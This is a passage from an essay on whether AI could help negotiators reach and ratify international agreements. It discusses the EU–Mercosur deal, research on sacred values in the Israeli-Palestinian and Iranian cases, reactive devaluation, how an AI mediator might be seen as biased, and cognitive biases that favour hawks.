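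The EU's trade agreement with Mercosur, a South American bloc, won the approval of EU governments in January 2026 and then stalled in the European Parliament. Negotiators had finished in December 2024, after about 25 years of intermittent talks. France and Poland opposed the agreement, largely because of their farmers, so the required majority of member states depended on Italy. Italy voted in favour after the European Commission offered governments earlier access to about €45 billion in farm funding, and the two blocs signed on 17 January. Four days later the Parliament voted 334 to 324 to ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the agreement was compatible with the EU's treaties, delaying its own vote on the agreement. In February the Commission announced that it would apply the trade terms provisionally anyway.

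### What AI could add before the vote

AI could help negotiators predict which terms would pass. According to Putnam, the negotiators at Bonn usually misjudged politics in one another's countries. An AI could read every relevant speech, vote and poll, then test many versions of an agreement. The 79 issues in the Amsterdam draft allowed 2⁷⁹ combinations, or about 600 billion trillion. The negotiators found one that every government preferred to the status quo. An AI with good estimates of what each parliament wanted might have found another that kept more than 40 of the changes.

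Researchers have made such predictions without modern AI. After the French and Dutch votes, König, Daimer and Finke (2008) estimated that the EU could rescue its reforms either by making concessions to the countries that had not yet ratified or by renegotiating the text with all members. The governments renegotiated the text, which led to the Lisbon Treaty. Irish voters rejected it in June 2008, then approved it 16 months later after the other governments gave guarantees on issues such as taxation and neutrality. A good forecast of what governments and parliaments will accept can still fail to predict what voters will do.

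Accurate forecasts would also expose bluffs. Suppose A claims that its legislature insists on at least 65, but B's AI correctly predicts that it would accept 55. If B's ratifiers would accept up to 70, the midpoint of the range falls from 67.5 to 62.5, and A loses 5 units. If they will not go above 60, the forecast makes possible a deal that A's bluff would have prevented. A government that expects to gain by exaggerating its domestic troubles may therefore not want its legislature to be easy to predict.

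Ratifiers with good forecasts might become more demanding. Putnam notes that a fully informed legislator would vote against a proposal, in hope of a better one, if the other side could easily improve it. If A's legislators learn that B's parliament would accept 70, they may reject 65. B's parliament, knowing that A's legislators would accept 55, may reject 65 too. Both sides could lose a deal they preferred to war.

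AI could also design side-deals for the ratifiers whose votes decide the result. The Carter administration offered public works projects to undecided senators to help pass the Panama Canal Treaty. Putnam argues that a concession should be judged by the votes it wins, whatever its value to the country as a whole. If a treaty is six votes short, a concession to dairy farmers that costs 1 unit and wins seven votes helps ratification more than a general tariff cut worth 10 units that wins three. An AI could compare thousands of such offers. But if legislators notice that undecided members get rewards, more of them will claim to be undecided.

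AI could explain a negotiated agreement to the public, as it might have done for voters in Cyprus. But opponents will have AI too, and their task is easier in one respect, because they don't have to agree on an alternative while supporters must defend a single text. In 1919, some American opponents of the Treaty of Versailles thought it punished the losers too severely, while others thought it was too lenient. Campaigners could use AI to show each voter the clause that voter would dislike most, even if this meant sending contradictory messages to different groups. In the US Senate, opponents need only 34 of the 100 votes to block a treaty.

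### Ratifiers who would still refuse

Some ratifiers have little reason to want any agreement. Putnam expects small-town barbers to be more isolationist than international bankers, because barbers lose less if cooperation fails. An AI might find a side-payment that wins them over. It would have a harder time persuading an opposition party that expects to win the next election if the president's treaty fails, because the party may value taking office more than anything in the treaty. Legislators who believe that disputed land belongs to their country by right may not want a payment.

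Sometimes the negotiator refuses terms that the legislature would approve. Putnam cites evidence that about 80% of the American public and the Senate would have supported the Treaty of Versailles with certain reservations, which Britain and France were willing to accept. President Woodrow Wilson told the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing." He urged Democratic senators to vote against the version with reservations, and in March 1920 it received 49 votes to 35, seven short of the required two-thirds. An AI could have counted the votes and shown Wilson that this version would pass if he supported it, but he had already refused it.

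## Can moral or ideological commitment rule out compromise?

Legislators who would refuse any payment for disputed land treat it as a sacred value, which is psychologists' term for something a person will not trade for money or other material gain. Sacred values need not be religious. *Omission and Compromise*, a study of Italian political groups, points out that people can also hold a flag or a national holiday sacred.

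A large enough offer can outweigh even a strong preference. The president who valued not conceding at 25 units would have signed for 75 units of territory, but if she held the territory sacred, no offer in exchange for it would be large enough. Bargaining models also assume that a bigger payment never makes a deal less attractive, but experiments on sacred values suggest that it sometimes does.

### How money and symbolic concessions affect opposition

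In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Participants counted as moral absolutists if they rejected any compromise on an issue in exchange for peace, however great the benefit to their own people. About 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and roughly 80% of the refugees were absolutists. The other participants also opposed compromise but did not rule it out in all circumstances.

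The researchers then randomly divided each group into thirds. One third judged a peace deal that contained a painful compromise, another judged the same deal with a material benefit added, and the rest judged it with a symbolic concession from the other side. Each group considered two sets of deals, one of which follows.

| Who judged the deal | Compromise | Added material benefit | Added symbolic concession |
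|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The US gives Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up any claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to homes in Israel | The US and EU give Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
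| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

Among the settlers and students who were not absolutists, the material benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition. Among absolutists in all three groups, it increased both. The absolutists were not reacting only to bribes from an enemy, because the settlers' money came from the United States, and in some versions the benefit was a life of peace and prosperity.

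Symbolic concessions made absolutists less hostile, even though the concessions changed almost nothing in practice. The settlers' deal already kept every refugee out of Israel. The odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust fell by about half. If 20% of a group were intensely angry, halving the odds would reduce that to about 11%. Among settlers, the odds of intense support for a violent response fell by three-quarters. People did not become noticeably more confident that the deals would work, so greater trust in the other side's promises probably does not explain the drop in hostility.

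Ginges and colleagues measured emotions and attitudes to violence in response to hypothetical deals. A settler who is less angry about losing the West Bank may still vote against a real treaty. Most of the comparisons also used one-tailed tests, which reach statistical significance more easily because they detect a difference only in the predicted direction. Even so, the average effect of symbolic concessions on settlers' support for violence was only borderline significant.

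*Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, a later study by Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), partly replicated the backfire effect. They recruited 1,997 Iranians online and asked 1,418 about giving up nuclear energy and the other 579 about giving up nuclear weapons. In each deal Israel would make the same sacrifice. Some participants also read that Iran would receive $40 billion, and others that it would face new sanctions if it refused. About 14% of the first group held nuclear energy sacred, and both the money and the threat made them less willing to approve the deal and more likely to expect public anger. Neither had a clear effect on the 13% of the second group who held nuclear weapons sacred.

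That might mean that Iranians feel differently about energy and weapons, but the evidence is weak. Only 75 people held weapons sacred, too few to detect a modest effect. When Dehghani and colleagues tested whether the backfire differed between energy and weapons, the difference fell just short of statistical significance for anger and far short for approval. The sample was also 83% male and highly educated, and over 40% lived abroad. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation had criticized an earlier, smaller experiment by the same team for relying too heavily on 11% who might be a fringe. A small minority can still matter if it is close to power, and the Iranians with sacred values seemed to feel closer to the regime. But Atran and Ginges worked on all of these experiments, so replications by unconnected researchers would be especially valuable.

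The share of people who hold a value sacred also varies widely between surveys. *How Gaza Sees the 2023–2025 War and the Future of the Israel-Palestine Conflict* (Atran, Rodriguez-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports a January 2025 survey of 500 Gazans, in which 30% would not trade the right of return for peace under any terms. Only 15% said the same about national sovereignty, yet 82% considered sovereignty more important than their family's safety. So people can care greatly about something without holding it sacred. These Gazans and the refugees in the 2007 study were different populations, so the two results do not show that absolutism declined.

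### Apologies that open negotiations

Leaders seem to want more than symbolic concessions. For *Reframing Sacred Values* (2008), Atran and Axelrod put similar trades to Israeli and Palestinian politicians in early 2007. Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected peace without a right of return, and rejected it more firmly when the researchers added American aid, saying "we do not sell ourselves for any amount". He said an apology would be important but only a beginning, because Palestinians had lost houses and land. Benjamin Netanyahu, then leader of the opposition, was open to discussing a Palestinian state if Hamas and the other factions recognized the Jewish people's right to one. He also wanted new Palestinian textbooks and a border that kept missiles out of range of Israel's main airport. Both men were speaking to researchers, so they risked nothing by giving these answers.

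People who refuse money for a moral wrong can come to accept it after an apology. In 1951 Israel badly needed funds, but refused to discuss compensation from West Germany until the German government publicly expressed remorse for the murder of Europe's Jews. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer did so in September, though he claimed that most Germans had detested the crimes, and reparations followed. Without the speech, the payments might have looked like an attempt to buy forgiveness. Atran and colleagues suggest a similar combination for the Palestinian right of return, in which Israel would apologize, admit a limited number of refugees and pay compensation. Palestinians could then keep the right in principle while negotiating how to apply it.

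An AI could help to find such combinations by studying what each side considers an insult or an acknowledgement, but it cannot make a gesture sincere. When the US defense secretary apologized for abuses at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, he blamed a few soldiers and insisted that American values were intact. Atran and Axelrod describe how many Arabs and Muslims dismissed the apology. People might react similarly if they learned that a leader had chosen an apology because an AI predicted it would work best. A symbolic concession can also violate the speaker's own sacred values, and it is then as hard to make as a concession of land.

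### Three reasons to refuse

Suppose three leaders each refuse to trade a hilltop shrine for farmland, and each says the shrine is sacred. They need different kinds of information.

One leader really would not give up the shrine at any price. Showing her that the farmland is worth twice as much as she thought will not help, and a larger offer may offend her. She might still respond to information about what her faith requires. If it requires access to the shrine and control of the prayers, but not a national flag over the gate, a deal may be possible. Atran and Axelrod compare this to the end of the Second World War, when the United States demanded Japan's unconditional surrender but let the emperor keep his throne. If her faith does require the flag, and the other side's faith requires its own, better information will only make the deadlock clear.

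Another leader would trade the shrine for 30 units of farmland, but calls it sacred because the other side might offer 40. An accurate forecast of the smallest offer she will accept would expose this bluff, just as an accurate forecast of a legislature's vote would expose a bluff about what it will ratify. Atran and Axelrod accept that politicians exploit sacred values in this way, but object to the common view among policymakers that all sacred values are "pseudo-sacred". Researchers can always explain a refusal afterwards by saying the person was holding out for honour or glory, but this does not help them predict what someone will do.

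Bluffing can create real sacred values. Iran's government has for years described its nuclear programme as an inalienable right, and the study found that people in rural provinces, who have less access to Western media, were more likely to treat the programme as sacred. It could not show that official rhetoric caused the difference. But if a leader persuades enough of her public that the shrine should not be sold at any price, she may be unable to sell it even when an AI finds a buyer at 40.

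The remaining leader believes that she has a duty to protect the shrine and that the other side would demolish it. Her objection sounds moral but depends on a prediction, so reliable evidence that the shrine would be safe, or a guarantee she trusted, could remove it. A real commitment may also contain false factual claims. Hamas's 1988 covenant cites the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery, and Hamas leaders admitted privately to Atran and Axelrod that the text might not be factual. They already had the correct information, and the obstacle was what they stood to lose by renouncing the claim publicly. A mediator in Northern Ireland said that overcoming such barriers there took nine years.

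Survey respondents have less reason to bluff than leaders do, so if a better offer makes them angrier, that suggests at least some of these commitments are real. Brain imaging offers weaker support. In *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, supporters of Lashkar-et-Taiba, a militant group allied with al-Qaeda, showed less activity in a brain region linked to deliberate control when they made choices about sacred values. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that they were weighing costs and benefits less. But as *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* cautions, such studies chose people for their extreme views, so their results may not apply to an ordinary voter or minister.

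### Would reflection bring people together?

If people's values prevent compromise, an AI might help them think about those values more carefully. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that humans make slow progress on moral questions because our brains are poorly suited to philosophy. AI could supply arguments that nobody has thought of, and let people explore the consequences of their principles for as long as they like.

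The hopeful view is that much moral disagreement is about facts. Two people may disagree over legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. If AI corrected their factual mistakes, and any errors of reasoning they would recognize once shown, they might agree. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill accept part of this argument but doubt that correcting such mistakes would produce general agreement.

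They point out that people now agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that only satisfying preferences matters will both want to cure malaria, but they would disagree much more if technology let them design lives to fit their theories. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views could move further apart as they do more. Similarly, two people who start from the same place and walk in directions that differ by 10 degrees are less than 2 metres apart after 10 metres, but about 17 miles apart after 100 miles.

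AI advisers might not correct this, because people would choose advisers with different training and tell them to reflect in different ways. One person might rely heavily on her first intuitions, while another might prefer simple principles and abandon any intuition that conflicts with them. If no moral truth exists independently of what people want, Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason why these procedures should lead to the same view. If one does exist, it may be so strange that people would not act on it even if they knew it.

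The walking analogy fits allies better than adversaries. Suppose two people start 100 miles apart and each walks 10 miles in a random direction. The typical distance between them (the root mean square) rises only to about 101 miles. Random moral reflection would likewise separate people who now agree much more than it would separate adversaries. It could still split a government or an alliance that has to approve a settlement together. Reflection may not be random, though, since adversaries who learn the same facts could move closer together.

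Moorhouse and MacAskill also set a very high standard, asking whether people would agree closely enough to create a nearly ideal long-term future. A border treaty requires only that both sides accept the border. Correcting factual mistakes could be enough for that, for instance where Israelis greatly underestimate how many Palestinians support negotiations. But better information can also reduce support for a deal, if people supported it because they underestimated the danger or overestimated their own share.

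Many people may not want to reflect without limits. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most would expect their views to survive reflection, see no point in it, or regard their more reflective selves as alien. Their example is buying your partner a birthday present. You might suspect that years of ethical thought would persuade you to spend the money on strangers, but buy the present anyway. Politicians similarly choose advisers who share their general outlook and ask them how to achieve its aims. An intent-aligned AI would accept the same limits. If a settler asks it how to keep her land, it has not been asked to examine whether she should want to.

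The idea that moral or ideological commitment can rule out compromise is a conjecture about human psychology, and the direct evidence is limited. Sheikh, Ginges and Atran, in *Sacred values in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict*, found that Palestinians who held issues in the conflict sacred were less open to social influence than others. But *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* reports that a concrete warning about the conflict's threat to Israel's democracy could shift the attitudes of non-religious Israelis, although the effect of information about losses depended on the audience. The people whose consent is hardest to get may also be the least likely to ask an AI to question their commitments.

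### Trading without agreeing

People with different values can compromise by trading, without coming to agree. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, competing for control of the future with animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering of wild animals. Each group has an even chance of winning everything, and values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so each expects 50 from competing. They could agree to remove most of the suffering animals but keep the large species that the ecologists love most. If each group values this outcome at 60, both prefer it to competing.

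The trade works because each group can satisfy its most important wishes first. It fails for a group that places little value on getting only part of what it wants. If half the resources are worth only a quarter as much to a group as all of them, it prefers a 50% chance of everything to a guaranteed half, because that chance is worth half as much as having everything. An example would be someone who regards a divided holy city as hardly better than a lost one. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

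Tomasik suggests that compromise with people who hold sacred values needs more than one currency, because they are more willing to concede one sacred value in return for another. Scientific American gives the example of selling an organ, which people find more acceptable if told it is the only way to prevent deaths. The symbolic deals in the 2007 experiments used the same principle. An AI could search for such exchanges as readily as it searches for payments, if its principal told it which things it must never put a price on.

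Groups that care about different things have the most to trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but honour different gods, and Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment. Annie can easily bargain with Claudia, for example by building a temple that spares a forest, but no act of worship serves both her god and Bob's. Israelis and Palestinians who hold the same hill in Jerusalem sacred are in a position similar to Annie and Bob's. Economic growth might help less in such conflicts than it seems to, since people who have satisfied their ordinary wants may spend more of their new wealth on ideological aims that have no limit.

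Moorhouse and MacAskill nevertheless think that trade offers more hope than moral agreement, partly because superintelligent AI could make contracts reliable and bargains almost effortless to find. They worry most about threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat thousands of them unless he pays her, and if she knows exactly what he holds sacred, she knows what to threaten. If she carries out the threat, Bob may be worse off than if he had never been able to bargain with her. A legal system could forbid such threats, but some sides might not agree to one, and it might not last.

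## Does it matter who proposes the compromise, and would an AI be a better source?

Even when a trade respects both sides' values, people judge its terms partly by who proposed them. Reactive devaluation means rating a proposal lower because an adversary made it. If a fair offer looks bad only because it came from an enemy, people could judge the same offer more favorably coming from an AI with no stake in the dispute.

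### The same plan under different names

The psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger studied this effect with colleagues at Stanford in the 1980s. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross 1995) describes one study in which researchers asked American pedestrians about a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to halve their long-range nuclear weapons and later abolish all their nuclear weapons. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had proposed the plan, but the researchers told some people that it came from President Reagan and others that it came from unnamed analysts. When the researchers named Reagan, 90% said the plan favoured the United States or treated both countries equally, compared with 80% for the analysts and 44% for Gorbachev. Naming neutral analysts instead of the Soviet leader closed about three-quarters of the gap between Gorbachev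 and Reagan, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes that an AI could propose compromises.

The effect also appeared in a dispute between Stanford students and their own university. Many students wanted the university to sell its investments in companies that operated in South Africa. The researchers asked students to compare two partial measures, and told some that the university was about to adopt one and others that it was about to adopt the other. Students tended to see whichever measure the university was ready to adopt as the smaller concession. An AI mediator might similarly make a package less attractive just by announcing that it was available. It could guard against this by asking each party to rank many packages before revealing which ones the other side would accept. A minister who then came to dislike a package could at least see how she had ranked it earlier.

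*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) tested people living with a conflict. In the first study, Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians than when they attributed it to Israel's government. In the second, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they believed the other side had written it.

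Jewish hawks and Arab respondents each thought that a proposal attributed to Israel's government, which was dovish (inclined to make concessions) at the time, was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish doves did not. The hawks could apparently be as suspicious of a proposal from their own people's government as of one from an enemy. They might also see an AI as dovish if a dovish cabinet had chosen it.

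The third study examined how people's different interpretations of the terms contribute to reactive devaluation. For instance, a clause about "security cooperation" may not specify who commands the patrols, and readers may assume different answers depending on who they think drafted it. An AI could reduce this problem, even if it weren't neutral, by replacing vague clauses with maps, dates and numbers. But people would still have some reason to care who wrote the proposal, because the author is often also the party that has to carry it out.

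### When is it reasonable to discount an enemy's offer?

Suppose the upstream state in the river negotiation offers to release 80% of the flow recorded at a particular gauge. The deal is worth 60 units to the downstream state if the gauge is accurate, but only 20 if it reads too low. Reaching no agreement is worth 35. The downstream state's experts think the two possibilities are equally likely, so the deal seems worth 40 on average and the cabinet should accept it.

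But the upstream state's engineers maintain the gauge and know whether it is accurate. Suppose their government would make this offer with 75% probability if the gauge reads too low and with 25% probability if it is accurate. The offer then raises the chance that the gauge reads too low from 50% to 75%, and the deal is worth only 30 on average. The cabinet is right to refuse terms that it would have accepted if it had learned nothing from the offer.

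An enemy's offer is good evidence that the deal suits the enemy. It is evidence that the deal is bad for the recipient only if the two sides are competing for the same things, or if the enemy knows something the recipient doesn't. If an upstream state mainly wants to fill its dam in winter and a downstream state mainly wants water in summer, an exchange can suit both. A cabinet would be wrong to reject that exchange just because the other side likes it.

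The pedestrians in the arms study knew little about either country's arsenal, while Gorbachev knew a great deal about his own. Sensible caution could therefore explain some of the difference between 80% and 44%. The Israelis who rated their own government's plan lower when it was falsely labeled may also have been reasoning sensibly from what they were told.

A speaker's accent should matter less, because it reveals almost nothing about the terms. *The influence of accent on the evaluation of trust-building efforts during conflict* (Grant, Shahwan and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 449 Jewish Israelis, taken four months before the October 2023 attack. Participants listened to a Palestinian delegate propose, in Hebrew, that both sides resume security cooperation and end violence. They all heard the same words, spoken with a heavy Arabic accent, a mild one or no detectable one. On an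 index from 1 to 7 of how favourable the proposal was for Israel, the average rating was 3.12 with the heavy accent, 3.42 with the mild accent and 3.52 with no detectable accent.

Only the difference between the heavy accent and no accent was statistically significant, and it was small. If one listener were picked at random from each of those two groups, the one who heard no accent would give the higher rating about 57% of the time. All three averages were below the midpoint of the scale, so the proposal was not popular even in perfect Hebrew. This study is the clearest case of the messenger mattering for a bad reason, but the effect is much smaller than the gap between Reagan and Gorbachev.

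Grant and colleagues attribute the difference to listeners' opinions of the delegate. Listeners judged him less competent and less warm when he had a heavy accent, but not significantly less trustworthy. However, they rated the proposal before they rated him, so disliking the proposal may have lowered their opinion of him.

AI speech translation could give every delegate a fluent voice in the audience's language, but it might not produce the same benefit. Listeners who heard perfect Hebrew may have given the delegate credit for learning it, and they would have no reason to if they knew software had produced the voice.

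### A neutral author does not hide the enemy's consent

Mnookin's *Why Negotiations Fail* (1993) lists reactive devaluation among four barriers that neutral third parties might help to overcome. A neutral proposer should help if people reject an offer only because it came from the enemy, but may not help at all if they are making a reasonable inference about what the enemy knows.

Suppose an AI with no stake in the river proposes the same gauge formula. The upstream state still has to accept it, and may be three times as likely to accept if the gauge reads too low. The deal takes effect only if the upstream state accepts, so the downstream state should value it on the assumption that the upstream state has accepted. The deal is again worth 30 on average, and the cabinet should again refuse. An AI auditor that checked the gauge would remove the cabinet's reason for suspicion, even if the upstream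 state had written the formula.

An enemy's acceptance of a compromise also seems to make people like it less. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession* (Maoz, 2006), Israeli Jews read a news report about a concession that Israel had proposed. They rated the concession more positively when told that the Palestinians had rejected it than when told that they had accepted it. The news affected doves but not hawks, perhaps because the hawks disliked the concession whatever the Palestinians thought of it. A leader who needs doves' votes to get a settlement approved could therefore lose some of their support when they hear that the enemy has agreed.

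An AI mediator could avoid part of this problem by privately asking both governments whether they accept a proposal, and telling them the answers only if both say yes. Each government would decide without knowing the other's answer, although a careful one would still ask why the other might accept. The method cannot work for a referendum on a signed treaty, because voters already know the enemy has agreed to it.

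### When the enemy is a better messenger

*Hope for peace may be encouraged by enemies in Israeli-Palestinian conflict* (2016), a summary from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes an experiment led by Oded Adomi Leshem at George Mason University. He showed 356 Jewish Israelis one of four videos of a Palestinian actor, who presented himself as either a peace activist or a militia member who had served time in an Israeli jail, and who was either optimistic or sceptical about peace. People who saw an optimistic video reported more hope, whichever role the actor played and whether they were on the left or the right.

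In a preliminary experiment, 70 Jewish Israelis read a newspaper article in which outside experts said the conflict could be resolved, and it did not make them more hopeful. An AI would also be an outside expert, so it might not raise hope either. But the two experiments do not show that enemies are better messengers than experts, because 70 people are too few to detect a modest effect and an article may move people less than a video. Neither experiment asked participants to accept any terms, and people can feel more hopeful about peace and still reject a particular border.

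An enemy's words might reasonably matter more because they provide information about the enemy. *Relational Barriers* (Bland and Ross, 2008) draws on years of work with people on both sides in Northern Ireland and in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and argues that each side must believe the other's plans include a bearable future for it. Its example is Nelson Mandela, who refused every proposal that would have preserved the power structure of apartheid but repeatedly described the place that white people would have in the new South Africa. An AI could have written the same speeches, but white South Africans would have learned nothing from them about what Mandela's movement intended to do with power.

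Bland and Ross also think that each side needs to see that the other's losses are real and heartfelt before it will accept losses of its own. A compromise that a machine produces in seconds shows neither side what the other found painful. If the upstream state's president explained on television why giving up summer electricity would hurt her country, the downstream public might value the concession more than if it read the same clause in an AI's draft. These are practitioners' judgements, not experimental findings, but they suggest that an AI should sometimes help an enemy make an offer in person instead of making it on the enemy's behalf.

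### Do people discount a message because an AI wrote it?

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues surveyed 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message in favour of it, and rated their support again. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers edited them only to correct factual errors. Some participants saw a label saying that an expert AI model wrote the message, others saw one saying that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label.

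The messages moved support by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. People who saw the AI label moved about 1 point less than people who saw the human label, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more. The AI label could therefore slightly reduce a message's effect, but it is very unlikely to remove most of it. Most participants believed the labels, including 94.6% of those who saw the AI label. When the researchers excluded people who did not believe them, the gap grew to 1.8 points and came close to statistical significance. Older participants who saw the AI label moved about 3 points less than those who saw the human label.

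These results don't show how enemies would respond to a peace proposal from an AI. Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose issues on which few people had strong views, such as whether colleges may pay student athletes and whether to import prescription drugs. Participants give up nothing by supporting one of these policies in a survey, but accepting a peace proposal may mean giving up land or forgiving a killing.

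The labels in the American experiment also named two experts with no obvious stake in the issue, so no participant read a message from an enemy. In the arms study, support dropped sharply when the author changed from neutral analysts to an enemy. The American result suggests that people might treat an AI about as well as an unknown human expert. Whether that would help depends on how much of the suspicion is about the author's name, and on whether both sides would see the AI as neutral.

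A direct test would take one peace plan and randomly tell people in both societies that it came from the enemy, their own government, independent analysts, an AI both governments had chosen, or an AI the enemy had brought. Half the people told of each source would also hear that the enemy had accepted the plan. If the jointly chosen AI had an advantage only among people who had not heard about the enemy's acceptance, that advantage would probably disappear by the time a treaty reached a vote.

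### What would make an AI suspect?

Even a fair proposal can make an AI look biased. Bland and Ross observe that people in a conflict tend to assume they see the facts objectively, so they expect an impartial third party to agree with them and interpret disagreement as hostile bias. Suppose state A sincerely thinks a fair division would give it 68 of the 100 disputed units, and state B thinks A should get 52. If an AI proposes 60, A will see a bias of 8 units towards B, and B will see a bias of 8 units towards A. Each will then look for a cause of the bias, and an AI system has several plausible ones.

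A government that has quarrelled with the home country of the company that built an AI may reasonably ask whether officials there could influence the system or read what the parties tell it. Bland and Ross warn that a weaker party that feels humiliated may respond coolly when powerful third parties propose an exchange of concessions, even if the exchange would leave it better off. Such a party might see an AI from a great power's leading company as speaking for that power.

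The training data provide another. If most of the text a model learned from came from one side's newspapers and historians, it may treat that side's vocabulary as neutral. A draft on Jerusalem that used only the name Temple Mount, or only Haram al-Sharif, would look partisan before anyone had read its terms. A model may also answer the same question differently in Hebrew and in Arabic, so each side could trust its own tests and accuse the other of tampering.

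An AI's proposal is most suspect when one party supplies the AI. Party A could write instructions that party B never sees, or run the model many times and show B only the answer that favours A most. Suppose a neutral model's proposals for A's share average 60, with a standard deviation of 3. The most favourable of 100 proposals will typically give A about 67 or 68. B should treat that proposal as A's own offer, even though a neutral model wrote it. If governments often presented their own demands as an AI's advice, even honest proposals from neutral systems would become less believable.

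Joint control would prevent this kind of selection. The two governments could agree in advance on the model, the documents it receives and the number of times it runs, and both could watch the run. They could also test the model beforehand by giving it thousands of invented disputes and then repeating each one with the parties' names swapped, which no human mediator would tolerate. If the model gives "Israel" 60 units of an imaginary valley and "Palestine" 50 units in exactly the same position, it favours one name over the other. The best time to run the test is before either side has seen a proposal for the real dispute, when neither knows whether it will want to call the model biased. Even a model that passed could still favour one side in the real negotiation, because it could recognise the parties from the history of the conflict whatever names the documents use.

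## Does AI advice make decision-makers more or less hawkish?

A model that treats both parties' names alike could still make a minister who consults it more willing to fight. How much harm or good it does depends on the errors the minister would have made without it. In a 2007 article in *Foreign Policy*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon claimed that such errors mostly favour hawks. The blog post *Do Biases Favor Hawks?* summarises their claim as saying that all known cognitive biases favour hawks over doves. *Hawkish Biases* (Kahneman and Renshon, 2009) says that the biases favour hawks "almost without exception".

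A hawkish bias is an error of judgement that makes confrontation look better, or concession worse, than the evidence supports. Kahneman and Renshon argue that a leader who listens to one hawk and one dove will tend to find the hawk more convincing than the hawk's arguments warrant, though they accept that suspicion is often justified.

### How common errors favour hawks

People tend to overrate themselves. In one survey, 94% of university professors thought they taught better than the average at their institution. Small-business founders typically put their chance of success at 80% or more, when the real rate was about a third. In a 2006 experiment by Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, paid volunteers led imaginary countries in a wargame, and most were too optimistic about how they would rank. Those who attacked without provocation were especially overconfident, though this link was statistically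 significant only among men.

Overconfidence can destroy a bargaining range. In the dispute between A and B, the range shrinks from 20 units to 10 if each side overrates its own chance of winning by 5 percentage points. If each overrates its chance by 10 points, only one deal is left.

The illusion of control makes this worse. Researchers gave people a button and asked them to make a particular colour appear on a screen. A computer chose the colour, but people believed they had a good deal of control over it. Each side in a conflict may likewise plan its own campaign carefully and forget that the enemy's plan matters just as much. Stress, which is common in a crisis, strengthens people's preference for strategies that make them feel in control, even when those strategies lead to worse results.

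People also tend to overestimate how much others' behaviour reflects their character rather than their circumstances, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. In a 1967 experiment by Jones and Harris, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers really thought. Even participants who knew that the writers had not chosen their side tended to guess that they believed what they wrote. People apply the error selectively to those they dislike. In interviews, political activists in Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria tended to attribute an adversary's hostile acts to its nature and its friendly acts to pressure. People who reason this way see an enemy that attacks as aggressive and an enemy that withdraws as having had no choice, so even withdrawing does not improve its reputation.

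Leaders make a related mistake when they assume that others can see their good intentions. Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state during the Korean War, wrote that the Chinese could have had no evidence that the advance towards their border threatened them. China had warned that it would intervene, and it sent almost 800,000 troops.

Loss aversion means that losing something hurts more than gaining the same thing pleases. Kahneman and two economists gave coffee mugs to half a class. The owners valued their mugs at $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued a mug at $3.50. A negotiator experiences her own concessions as losses and the other side's as gains. If two countries each cut their arsenals by 10% and each feels its own cut twice as strongly as its rival's, both will think they got a bad deal.

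People also tend to gamble to avoid losses. Most would rather take a 90% chance of losing $1,000 than lose $900 for certain, although the average loss is the same. Leaders who are losing a war face a similar choice between a settlement that confirms the loss and more fighting that will probably increase it. Fearon's argument that a bargaining range exists assumes that neither leader prefers a gamble to its average result, so for these leaders there may be no such range. Kahneman and Renshon's list also includes reactive devaluation, the tendency to value a proposal less because an adversary made it.

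### Do real leaders make these errors, and do some errors favour doves?

Kahneman and Renshon relied mainly on experiments unrelated to war, and they offer the biases as hypotheses for historians to check. Nobody can prove that a bias caused a particular decision, because nobody knows what an unbiased leader would have done. They also admit that leaders should sometimes have been more suspicious. In the 1930s, for example, many European politicians attributed Hitler's behaviour to Germany's circumstances when they should have looked at his character.

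Some of the same errors can help doves. An optimist may expect too much from negotiations as well as from war. Loss aversion makes people cling to what they have. For example, when Harvard added new health plans, existing employees mostly kept their old ones, while new employees chose differently. Starting a war means losing peace, so loss aversion might discourage a leader from starting one, even if it later discouraged her from giving back captured land. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) also cites research finding that people blame harmful actions more than equally harmful inaction, which gives a leader some reason to wait instead of attacking.

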